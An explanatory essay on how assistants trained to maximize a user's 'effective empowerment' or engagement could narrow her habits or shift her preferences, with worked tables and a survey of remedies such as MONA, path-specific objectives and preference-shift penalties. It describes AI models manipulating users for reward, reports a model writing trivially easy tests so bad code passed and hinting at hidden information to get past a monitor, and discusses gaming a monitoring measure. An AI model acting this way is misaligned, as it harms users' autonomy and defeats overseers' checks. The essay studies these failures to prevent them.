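If she stops letting the dog choose, her effective empowerment rises by half. A home assistant could cause this by asking for a destination before it opens the gate. She can still reach both places, but she enjoyed letting the dog choose and has lost that. The formula treats the dog's choices only as noise.

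Capacity stays at 1 bit throughout because it is the largest value that any mix of actions could produce. An assistant that could shape a person's habits and was rewarded for effective empowerment would therefore push those habits towards the mix that achieves capacity. That mix may be narrower or broader than what the person does now, depending on how reliable her actions are.

The man with the brain-controlled wheelchair reached six of his eight rooms on 95% of attempts, but the other two on only half. He could lose something more important than a pleasure. The assumption here is that a failed trip is equally likely to end in any of the other seven rooms.

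| What he asks for | Effective empowerment |
|---|---|
| All eight rooms equally often | 2.04 bits |
| Only the six easy rooms | 2.24 bits |
| A difficult room on one trip in 40, otherwise an easy one | 2.25 bits |
| All eight equally often, after engineers make every room 95% reliable | 2.57 bits |

A wheelchair trained on this measure would receive more reward once its user had almost stopped going to two rooms. The habit that maximizes its reward still includes an occasional trip to them, because a rare action with its own distinct result carries a lot of information when it works. So the exact measure can reward a drastic cut in how often someone does something, but it doesn't reward abandoning these rooms completely.

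The last row is encouraging because making the two difficult rooms reliable would raise the reward by more than twice as much as discouraging him from visiting them. But a learning system would first find whichever change is easier, and his brain signals for those rooms may be very hard to tell apart, which would make them hard to make reliable.

### A model that misreads some actions

Computing the exact value is often impractical, so programs may use a lower bound instead. A model *q* estimates how probable each action was, given the outcome, and the program calculates

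estimate = H(action) + E[log₂ *q*(action | outcome)]

where E is the average over what the person does. The logarithm is zero when the model is certain of the right action and becomes more negative as the model gives that action a lower probability. A perfect model makes the estimate exact, and any other model makes it too low.

Suppose a man spends each evening painting, writing letters, sewing or mending clocks, all equally often. Each activity leaves different traces on the table, so his effective empowerment is 2 bits. From these traces, the assistant's model gives the right activity a probability of 1 after painting or letter-writing, but 1/8 after sewing or clock-mending. Since log₂ 1/8 is −3 and he sews or mends clocks on half of all evenings, the average log probability is −1.5, and the estimate is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 bits.

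If he gives up sewing and clocks, the estimate rises to 1 bit, while the true value falls from 2 bits to 1. An engineer watching the estimate would think the man's empowerment had doubled.

This model is worse than guessing, which would give the right answer a probability of 1/4. The reward for narrowing depends heavily on how wrong the model is:

| Probability of the right answer after sewing or clock-mending | Estimate if he does all four equally | Estimate if he only paints and writes | Share of evenings on sewing and clocks that maximizes the estimate |
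|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 bits | 1 bit | 50% |
| 1/2 | 1.5 bits | 1 bit | 33% |
| 1/4 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 20% |
| 1/8 | 0.5 bits | 1 bit | 11% |

A probability of 1/2 might mean that the model had narrowed his activity to sewing or mending clocks but couldn't tell which. An assistant would then lose reward by stopping him from doing either, though it would gain a little if he did them less often. Persuading him to give them up entirely would earn more reward than leaving him alone only if the model did worse than guessing. That could happen if its training data came from someone else, or from the years before he took up sewing.

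Retraining would normally fix this, because his sewing supplies the examples the model lacks. But if the assistant has already steered him away from sewing, the model gets no new ones. The Chinese video platform may have had a similar problem when it underestimated people's interest in celebrities and so rarely showed them any.

Retraining on the narrower habit could even make it harder for him to go back. Suppose the retrained model assigns the right answer a probability of 1/1,024 after sewing or clock-mending, because neither has appeared in its data for months. If he returned to all four activities, the estimate would be 2 − 5 = −3 bits, and the assistant would lose 4 bits of reward. The estimate can be negative because it is only a lower bound on mutual information, which is never below zero.

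Reddy and colleagues use a related lower bound for their interfaces and refit it to data from each one. They stop each fit after 1,000 training steps so that the user doesn't have to wait, and argue that only the ranking of the interfaces matters. This is reasonable if the error is about the same for every interface. But if the unfinished estimate is further off when people use an interface in varied and complicated ways, the ranking will favour interfaces that people use in simple ways.

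The method in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* doesn't use this bound directly. Its estimate is correct, up to a constant, once its networks have converged. Before then, its errors could go in either direction, so they don't necessarily reward narrowing what a person does.

### When the estimate favours variety

If a person's actions are reliable and the model is accurate, narrowing what they do lowers the estimate. With an accurate model, the estimate would fall when the man gave up two hobbies. The woman in the clear hallway also lost effective empowerment when she began to favour the kitchen over the garden.

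In her case, the assistant would gain by breaking her habit. It could make the kitchen slightly unpleasant until half her trips were to the garden, even when all she wanted was a cup of tea. So an estimate that protects variety can still reward interfering with what someone wants.

Ellis and colleagues acknowledge that a language model's surprise, which they use as the estimate, only roughly approximates H(action). Surprise also leaves out H(action | outcome), so the estimate doesn't depend on whether the text achieved anything. A programmer who typed letters at random would score 4.7 bits per letter, even if she deleted them all a minute later.

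The score also depends on how much information the language model has about her habits. Suppose she names every loop counter "walrus", and the model gives that name a probability of 1 in 10,000. Each use scores 13.3 bits, although it carries no information for anyone who knows she always uses that name.

Empower uses surprise only to decide where to stop writing, so an eccentric programmer would probably get shorter suggestions. But if a developer used the same score to reward the assistant, making her more eccentric would increase its reward.

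### When an assistant could profit

These calculations matter in practice only if an assistant's training lets it profit from a change in someone's habits. That takes three conditions:

- The assistant can influence what the person habitually does.
- Its horizon is long enough for the later gain to exceed the cost of changing her.
- Its estimate rises when she narrows her behaviour, either because the program recalculates it from her current habits, as with the dog walk, or because its model misreads some of her actions, as with the sewing.

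The horizon depends on the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's value once for each step of delay. Suppose discouraging the woman from letting the dog choose lowers her effective empowerment from 0.67 to 0.5 bits for a while, perhaps because the gate keeps sticking, and then raises it to 1 bit permanently.

| Discount factor | Longest period of discouragement that pays |
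|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 0.9 | 10 steps |
| 0.99 | 109 steps |
| 0.999 | 1,098 steps |

Empower's training doesn't meet these conditions. Its training examples came from finished programs, and Ellis and colleagues set the discount factor to 0. The untrained version of the assistant estimates surprise, and it stays fixed. Empower may still change how people program, but its training didn't reward it for doing so.

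Repeated retraining could change habits without such a reward. Suppose 82% of programmers would write a certain line the same way, which is just enough for Empower to complete it at the threshold of 0.32 bits. The assistant starts filling it in, and a quarter of the others accept the suggestion, so 86.5% of new programs contain that line. If the company retrains the surprise model on these programs, the line's surprise falls from 0.29 bits to 0.21. This leaves more room below the threshold, so the next version may also write part of the following line.

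The method in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* comes closer to meeting the conditions, because it keeps updating its estimate from the person's latest behaviour. But the experiments used a discount factor of 0.9, which gives a horizon of about ten steps. In the grid world, each step is a single move, so ten steps would take a real person a few seconds, which is far too short to change a habit. An assistant would have more opportunity to change habits if it made one decision a day or had a discount factor much closer to 1.

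The theorem that links effective empowerment to a person's reward assumes a long horizon, so its guarantee applies where a sustained effort to change someone could become worthwhile for the assistant. The theorem doesn't rule out such an effort, because its proof assumes that the person's actions may depend on the assistant but the distribution of her goals does not.

A short horizon isn't complete protection, because an outer loop like the one in Krueger and colleagues' experiments can still favour behaviour whose reward comes later. Similarly, a company that ran A/B tests on several home assistants and kept the one with the highest empowerment score might choose one that narrows what its users do.

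### Repairs and what they cost

Replacing effective empowerment with capacity removes the reward for changing the person's habits, since capacity doesn't depend on them. But recordings show only what the person does, and a program that learns from them must also predict the results of actions she rarely or never takes in order to estimate capacity. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives this as a reason for using effective empowerment instead.

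Capacity also gives an assistant no reason to protect habits. If the assistant talks the woman out of going to the river, her capacity is still 1 bit. An assistant also rewarded for something else, such as finishing the walk on time, could narrow her behaviour without penalty.

The assistant could even raise her capacity by spoiling one of her choices. If it kept the gate shut whenever she let the dog choose, that action would reliably leave her in the garden. She would then have three actions with three distinct results, and her capacity would rise from 1 bit to 1.58 bits.

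A designer could instead calculate the estimate for a fixed mix of actions. If the calculation treats the woman's three actions as equally likely, the walk scores 0.67 bits whatever she does. AvE's random simulations do roughly this. However, equal use is an arbitrary assumption. And if the mix includes only the actions available to her, the assistant can still raise the score to 1 bit by removing her option to let the dog choose.

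The mix could also come from her habits before the assistant arrived. That would be more realistic at first but would gradually become outdated. If she injured her ankle and no longer wanted to walk to the river, the assistant would still keep the path there clear.

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* compares a bystander's effective empowerment with the trained assistant to the bystander's effective empowerment with a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random. A designer could make the same comparison for a user. It would reveal an assistant that had made the user's actions less effective, but it would count the end of the dog's choices as an improvement, from 0.67 bits to 1.

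For the man with four hobbies, the problem is the decoder, here the model that infers his actions from their results. Freezing the decoder would preserve its ability to recognize sewing after he gives it up. But if it misidentified sewing at the start, freezing it would make both the error and the reward for exploiting that error permanent.

Widening the decoder is better. If the model learns to recognize all four activities, the estimate is 2 bits when the user does them all and 1 bit when he does two. But someone has to collect the examples. The company could ask him to sew now and then, which is a nuisance, or use recordings of other people, who may sew differently. A wider decoder also doesn't help with the dog walk, where the uncertainty comes from the dog.

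### Counting what the person could achieve

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose a measure built on possible goals rather than on habits. Their robot doesn't try to guess what a person wants. For each goal *g* she might have, it estimates the probability *V* that she would achieve it if she tried, and then calculates

power = log₂ Σ *V*(*g*)^ζ

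where the sum covers all the goals. A person who can reliably choose any of *k* goals has log₂ *k* bits of power. Heitzig and Potham set ζ above 1, and use 2 in their experiment, so that reliable results count for more than lucky ones.

Of the repairs considered here, this formula comes closest to rewarding the right thing. In the wheelchair example with ζ = 2, the man has 2.56 bits of power. He keeps them if he stops asking for the two difficult rooms, because he could still try to reach them. Making those rooms as reliable to reach as the others raises his power to 2.85 bits, and removing them from the menu lowers it to 2.44.

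But it requires much more knowledge. The robot needs a good model of the world, a list of possible goals and a model of how well people pursue them. Mistakes in any of these could bring narrowing back.

Menu length is one example. A robot that maximized capacity would offer as many options as possible. Heitzig and Potham's robot allows for people's mistakes, so it offers about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) options, where β measures how reliably a person picks the best one. With ζ at 2, it offers about six options if β is 2 and nineteen if β is 3. In the model, a person with a β of 2 picks the option they want 60% of the time from a menu of six, but 28% of the time from a menu of twenty.

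A shorter menu may help someone who finds long ones confusing. But if the robot underestimates her ability, it will hide options she could have used, and she will have fewer chances to show that the estimate was wrong.

The robot can also gain by moving people into situations where they choose more reliably, which could mean turning off a noisy television or keeping someone to familiar tasks. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge the underlying incentive, which arises when β varies with the situation.

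Habits create another difficulty. Heitzig and Potham's model of a person mixes deliberate choice with habit. Suppose the woman in the hallway acts on habit half the time, whatever she wants, and otherwise goes where she wants. The formula then gives:

| Her habit | Reaches the kitchen when she wants it | Reaches the garden when she wants it | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen and garden equally often | 75% | 75% | 0.17 bits |
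| Kitchen nine times in ten | 95% | 55% | 0.27 bits |

The narrower habit scores higher because squaring the probabilities gives more credit for one very reliable goal and one doubtful goal than for two middling ones. If ζ were 1, the two habits would score the same. The gain is small, but explicitly modelling a person's options doesn't automatically remove the reward for strengthening her habits.

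Heitzig and Potham list further risks. Their robot might give people false beliefs about one another if true beliefs would make everyone less able to reach their goals. Its training might also produce a "convenient" but inaccurate model of the world, particularly of how people behave. For example, a robot that wrongly assumed its user could manage everything by herself would give itself a high score for doing nothing. To discourage dependence, Heitzig and Potham suggest making the robot assume a small chance that it will later start acting at random, which would give it a reason to leave people able to cope without it.

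Their robot can also make actions more reliable, without discouraging any of them, by asking for confirmation. In their example, a person gives the wrong command 10% of the time, and the discount factor is 0.99. The robot does best by asking her to confirm twice. This raises her chance of getting what she wants from 90% to nearly 99%, after a small deduction for the delay.

So far the evidence for this approach is theoretical, apart from one small simulation. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and step aside for a simulated person, although it had no information about the person's destination. Heitzig and Potham call for independent attempts to make the approach fail and for tests with real people.

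### Influencing and being influenced

A person also has to respond to the world, and an empowerment score can miss this. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent's *plasticity* as how much its observations influence its later actions. Someone who does the same thing whatever she sees has no plasticity, and she has no effective empowerment either, because her actions don't vary.

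Abel and colleagues treat an agent and its environment as two systems exchanging signals. They define the agent's plasticity as the environment's influence on it, and prove that this always equals the environment's empowerment. If a user's environment consisted only of her assistant, her plasticity would equal the assistant's empowerment over her, and her empowerment would equal the assistant's plasticity.

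An assistant can't give a user influence over it without responding to what she does, which is good in one respect. But a designer who worried about her getting stuck in her habits couldn't fix that by rewarding the assistant for keeping her flexible, because a reward for her plasticity would also reward the assistant's power to influence her.

Abel and colleagues also prove that an agent can't have the maximum of both over the same period, because the two directions of influence share the limited information that an exchange of signals can carry. If a woman and her assistant each send ten yes-or-no signals, they have about 10 bits of influence to share. She could decide every time while the assistant follows, or the assistant could decide at random while she follows, but they can't both have 10 bits.

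Their illustration is a mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a light and a lever. At one end, the lever does nothing and the light changes at random, so the mouse can learn about the light but not control it. At the other end, the lever controls the light completely, so the mouse learns nothing new from watching it. The rooms in between allow some learning and some control.

Because of this tension, an assistant that maximizes effective empowerment can be rewarded for making a person's choices less sensible. Suppose the woman with the dog always walks to the river on dry evenings and to the park on wet ones. An assistant that can see the weather can predict every walk, so it learns nothing more from her choice about where she will end up. Her effective empowerment, given the weather, is zero. It would be 1 bit if she ignored the weather and chose at random, so the assistant would get a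 higher reward if it led her to do that.

The theorem is weaker than this example and doesn't prove that an empowering assistant must make people unresponsive. It applies to influence over the same stretch of time, and Abel and colleagues note that an agent could alternate between learning and control.

Measuring plasticity could still help an auditor notice someone whose behaviour no longer responds to anything new. The measure would need careful interpretation, because everyone in an environment that never behaves randomly has a plasticity of zero, however attentive they are. Abel and colleagues leave experiments and practical estimation methods to future work.

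### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have tested whether an assistant trained on an empowerment estimate narrows its user's range of behavior. Such a test needs a user whose behavior can change. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, the simulated user and bystander keep the same policies throughout, though the paper acknowledges that real people might adapt if an assistant repeatedly disempowered them. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* mentions experiments in which the simulated human learns alongside the assistant, but it does not report their results separately.

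Reddy and colleagues studied people who adapted to an interface while the program refitted its estimate, but the researchers chose the targets. Programmers tried Empower only briefly, and it didn't learn from them.

A simulation would be an easy place to start. Researchers could give the man in the wheelchair a rule that makes him less likely to ask for a room each time he fails to reach it. They would train one wheelchair with that rule and another with his requests held constant, then test both on men who follow the rule. If the first wheelchair left its users with fewer rooms, that would show it had learned to exploit their discouragement. Researchers could then repeat the comparison with capacity and with Heitzig and Potham's measure of power to see which repairs work when the assistant has to learn its estimate instead of receiving the exact value.

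## Ways to remove the incentive

Discouraging a user's difficult trips raises a wheelchair's reward only if its training counts the easier trips he makes later. One remedy is to reward each action only for its immediate result. Others keep the long horizon but change which results count, or directly penalize changes in the user. Researchers designed most of these remedies for recommenders and language models, but they could apply to any assistant that learns from rewards.

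### Shorter horizons

Suppose the recommender that had to choose between a calm and an inflammatory article can also show clickbait:

| Article | Click today | Click tomorrow | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 60% | 60% | 1.2 |
| Inflammatory, which agitates the reader | 50% | 90% | 1.4 |
| Clickbait, which costs the reader's trust | 70% | 40% | 1.1 |

With a two-day horizon, the recommender still picks the inflammatory article. If the horizon is shortened to one day, it picks the clickbait, because the next day's loss no longer counts. It doesn't pick the calm article in either case.

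*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* uses similar cases to explain why researchers disagree about horizons. A longer horizon lets a system learn plans with more steps and gives influence more time to increase reward, but it also lets the system account for influence that later backfires. In the paper's main example, Bob objects to conspiracy videos and values the first at −100. Watching it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then values each further video at +100. Converting him produces a positive total reward only if the system looks at least three videos ahead.

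A short horizon also rules out useful plans, such as a language tutor assigning dull exercises that help months later. In *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) address this by including in each step's score an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later. Training maximizes only the current step's score. They prove that a system trained this way has an instrumental control incentive on the current step's state and reward, but not on any later state or reward.

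Researchers tested MONA on a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, which wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that were correct but so simple that bad code passed, much as a recommender might make its user easier to please. The model trained with MONA learned from the same scores and received less reward in training, but its code did better on tests that the researchers had held back.

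With MONA, the overseer has to judge a step before seeing its results. In another task, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the new text. Knowing the nationality would have raised its score. Ordinary training taught the model to hint at the nationality through its tone, while MONA didn't. But the hints returned when approval depended on a frozen model's later decision. So ratings that people give after acting on an assistant's advice would be a risky source of approval.

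Models trained with MONA miss good plans that the overseer can't recognize as good. MONA also doesn't stop a model from winning approval with a single flattering answer, and the filters in Williams and colleagues' experiments didn't reliably prevent this either. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for today's systems and would try better monitoring first.

Assistants may learn to flatter users with little or no optimization for long-term outcomes. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) simulated conversations in which a language-model assistant chose between candidate replies. Choosing replies for user agreement alone achieved 95% of the gain in predicted retention (whether people keep coming back) that came from using a mixture of many signals. Choosing them directly for predicted retention achieved less than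 half of the mixture's gain. If real users behave like this, a company that stopped optimizing for retention but kept rewarding agreement would change very little. However, the retention figures are a model's predictions about simulated users.

Some researchers want to train chat assistants for longer-term outcomes. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) argues that feedback on single responses misses delayed harm, such as the loss of skills. *Position* (2026), which calls for optimizing language models for well-being, adds that companies rarely measure long-term outcomes and that these are hard to turn into training signals. Training for longer-term outcomes could account for delayed harm, but someone would have to decide whose welfare to optimize and by which values, as *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* acknowledges.

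### Ignoring effects on preferences

A designer can also keep the long horizon and remove only the reward that comes from changing the user. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate, as a person's political beliefs might be. The paper's *path-specific objective* scores an action by the reward the action would earn if the delicate part developed as it would have after some default action. Unlike several fixes for reward tampering, this objective allows for preferences that affect what the user does next.

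If the designer takes the calm article as the default and treats the reader's mood as delicate, the inflammatory article now scores 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1, because the calculation leaves out the reader's agitation. The clickbait also scores 1.1, because the reader's loss of trust still counts, and the calm article scores highest at 1.2. The result depends heavily on what the designer treats as delicate. If she had included trust, the clickbait would have scored highest at 1.3.

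Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point and a short one earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. With the path-specific objective, the agent calculates its reward as if the person would stay where she is, so it takes the long path. If she falls in for some other reason, it takes the short path. A recommender with this objective could likewise respond to a new interest that its user developed elsewhere.

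The difficulty is to work out how the user's preferences would have developed after an action that the system didn't take. Beyond a single step, no experiment can measure the objective without further assumptions, because it combines the results of one action with the preferences that would have followed another. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three approximations:

- simulate the user under a default policy that the designers trust;
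- assume a rule for how preferences normally drift;
- hold the preferences fixed, which is roughly what the separately trained user model proposed by Everitt and colleagues does.

They tried all three in Krueger and colleagues' toy news service, treating readers' interests as delicate and their loyalty as fair to influence. Each slowed the change in interests without meaningfully reducing accuracy, but none stopped the change. Under the simulation's rules, interests drifted somewhat even when the recommender chose articles at random.

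Removing an incentive can't prevent this kind of accidental change. If the inflammatory article had a 65% chance of a click today, it would score 1.25 and beat the calm one on today's clicks alone. The reader would end up just as agitated as if the recommender had an incentive to agitate her. Path-specific objectives are therefore safe only if the delicate part is also "stable", meaning that actions chosen without an incentive to change it seldom do harm. One example can disprove stability, but Farquhar and colleagues say proving it is an open problem.

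Krueger and colleagues point out that removing a system's incentive to change people is different from giving it an incentive to keep them the same. They often prefer the first, because people should be free to change their minds in response to good arguments.

### Penalizing the shift itself

A penalty on preference shifts covers accidental changes as well. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose predicting the shifts that a new recommender would cause before anyone deploys it:

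1. Collect records of what earlier recommenders showed people and what they chose.
2. Train a neural network to estimate a person's next preferences from her history. Nobody can observe preferences directly, so the researchers assume a formula for how preferences lead to choices, and train the network until its estimates account for the choices in the records.
3. Simulate the new recommender. It offers the simulated person a list of items, she picks one, the network updates its estimate of her preferences, and the cycle repeats.
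4. Compare the resulting preferences with a baseline that the designers consider safe.

Their two baselines are the person's initial preferences and the *natural shift*, meaning the preferences she would develop if a recommender showed her items at random. For each item she chooses, they calculate how much less she would have valued it with the baseline preferences.

With equal weights, the penalty amounts to scoring each item by the sum of its values under the user's current, initial and natural preferences. Suppose the recommender has made a user keen on politics, so a political video is worth 0.9 under her current preferences but only 0.3 under each of the other two. It scores 1.5. A cookery video worth 0.6 under all three scores 1.8, so the recommender does better to show her the cookery video, even though she would currently enjoy it less.

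The simulation represented each user's preferences as a direction on a circle. By design, choices were less random in two regions of the circle, so a recommender could get more engagement from users whose preferences moved there. Without a penalty, a recommender trained by long-horizon reinforcement learning drove users' preferences into one of these regions. A short-horizon recommender did this too, but less strongly.

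| Recommender | Value by current preferences | By initial preferences | By natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short horizon, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long horizon, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The penalty kept users closer to both baselines, but it reduced the long-horizon recommender's engagement by about 30%, which many companies would consider a lot. The penalized recommenders were trained to maximize the sum, so their higher sum isn't independent evidence that users were better off.

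These recommenders trained on the simulated users' true behaviour, which a company wouldn't know. When Carroll and colleagues trained them on the learned model instead, the penalized long-horizon version still did far better, with a true sum of 15.52 against 3.36 for the unpenalized one. The learned model ranked the two correctly but estimated the unpenalized one's sum at 7.17, more than twice its true value. Real people would probably be harder to model, and the assumed formula for their choices could be wrong.

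The natural shift is also hard to define. Ideally, Carroll and colleagues would use the preferences that someone would develop with access to all the content and the ability to take it in. Random lists are a practical substitute, but their content depends on the catalogue. If 80% of a news service's stories are about crime, a random list will show mostly crime, and a reader's growing fear of strangers might count as natural. The penalty also discourages changes that people would welcome. If someone discovers opera through a recommender, their preferences move away from both baselines, and the recommender loses reward.

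### Whose preferences should count

The penalty uses a person's earlier or natural preferences as a baseline, which gives those preferences authority over the person's current ones. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* examines that choice in a decision process where the user's reward function can change along with the rest of the world. An action then has several values, one for each version of the reward function, and the designers have to decide which to maximize.

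| Preferences that count | What the optimal assistant may do |
|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | Turn him into a conspiracy theorist |
| Those he ends up with | Do the same, even if it plans only one step ahead |
| Those he starts with | Leave him alone, or keep him a conspiracy theorist if he was one already |
| Those he would have developed without the assistant | Never help him to improve on them |
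| A set that the designers consider correct | Apply the designers' values to him |

Periodic retraining doesn't necessarily free a user who starts out as a conspiracy theorist, because when asked again what he wants to watch, he says he wants more of the same videos.

Counting a person's initial preferences does not always protect him either. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek most wants to be a poet but would dislike being one. An assistant that optimized for his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he became.

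Other objectives limit influence instead. One maximizes momentary satisfaction but allows only policies under which the person's preferences develop as they would without the assistant. Another lets the assistant act only if no version of the person that could come about would rather have had no assistant. In Bob's case, both rules prevent the assistant from doing anything. A fully short-sighted objective avoids that, but an assistant following it can still choose clickbait.

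The paper compares eight objectives and finds that each either allows objectionable influence or is too cautious to be practical. The comparison assumes that the designers already know everyone's preferences and how they change, so better data wouldn't solve the problem. The payoffs alone also can't determine which influence is objectionable. If the assistant pushed Bob towards exercise instead of videos, and he hated it in the first week but loved it afterwards, many people would want the assistant to keep pushing, even if every payoff stayed the same.

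### Asking people how they want to change

Someone may enjoy celebrity gossip but wish she didn't. Ashton and Franklin call such a wish a *meta-preference*, a preference about another preference. They argue that without knowing people's meta-preferences, neither path-specific objectives nor penalties can distinguish welcome changes from unwelcome ones. People also care how they change. Someone may be pleased with a new interest in politics if she developed it by reading, but troubled if she learns that an app cultivated it.

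Ashton and Franklin suggest that if a recommender could predict how an item would change its user, it should ask for her consent before showing it, much as film ratings warn viewers about a film's content. It could also tell her what it has inferred about her, such as a taste for 1970s musicals, and let her say whether she agrees. Asking for consent requires predictions like those of Carroll and colleagues, with the same risk of error.

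They admit that a recommender might change someone's meta-preferences to get their permission. They say meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences, but how easily a recommender could change them is unknown. The way a recommender asks for permission can also affect the answer, since *Constructive Alignment* reviews evidence that people partly construct their preferences while answering questions about them. For example, people like a medical treatment better when told its survival rate than when told the equivalent death rate. "Would you like to discover new viewpoints?" would probably get more agreement than "May we change your political interests?", even if the same articles followed. A recommender scored on how often people consent would learn to use the first wording.

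Meta-preferences can also conflict over time. In an example from *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Alice tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later tells it to forget that and order fast food. Her first instruction is a very clear meta-preference, but it doesn't cover whether she may take it back.

### Watching for changes in use

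Each remedy depends on a model or a judgement that could be wrong, so developers would still need to check what happens to users. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, review ways to follow chatbot users over time. The randomized trials they describe lasted three to twelve weeks. Such trials can show what caused a change, but some participants drop out, and the rest know that researchers are recording their conversations. Mitchell and colleagues recommend measuring things such as loneliness and mental effort with established questionnaires. They warn that a language model's guesses about the same things from people's messages are weak approximations unless researchers validate them.

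Questionnaires could easily miss a person who feels fine but does fewer things. No published trial of a learned assistant seems to have tracked the size of its users' action repertoires. A company could do so by giving a random holdout group a version of its home assistant that follows commands but never learns. Every few months, it could also switch off learned behaviour for two weeks in some of the other homes. If people in the holdout group did an average of 12 different things in the evenings, the results might look like this:

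| Learning on | Learning switched off | Holdout group | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 12 | No narrowing |
| 9 | 12 | 12 | The assistant discourages some activities while it is learning |
| 9 | 9 | 12 | The assistant has changed people's habits or wants |
| 9 | 9 | 9 | Something else, such as winter |

In the third case, someone would have to ask people whether they missed the other activities. Two weeks may also be too short for an old habit to return.

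Taking the assistant away completely tests whether people can still manage without it. The experiment that followed students for a month after they stopped using ChatGPT tested this for creativity. But a disabled person who can't turn on the lights without her assistant would do less while it was gone, and that would show only that the assistant was useful.

The count depends on how long the company watches. Someone who cooks one of ten dishes at random every night will cook about five different ones in a week and nearly all ten in a month, so the company has to compare periods of equal length. It also has to choose categories of activity narrow enough to show what people give up.

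The company should keep this measure out of the assistant's reward. Farquhar and colleagues warn that training a system against a monitor can teach it to evade the monitor. Their loan experiment is only weak evidence for this, because the model hid the applicant's nationality even in a run where a coding mistake rewarded the model for mentioning it. But the size of a repertoire would be easy to inflate. An assistant could get each user to try a new two-minute activity every evening, and the count would rise even if nobody went back to anything they had given up.
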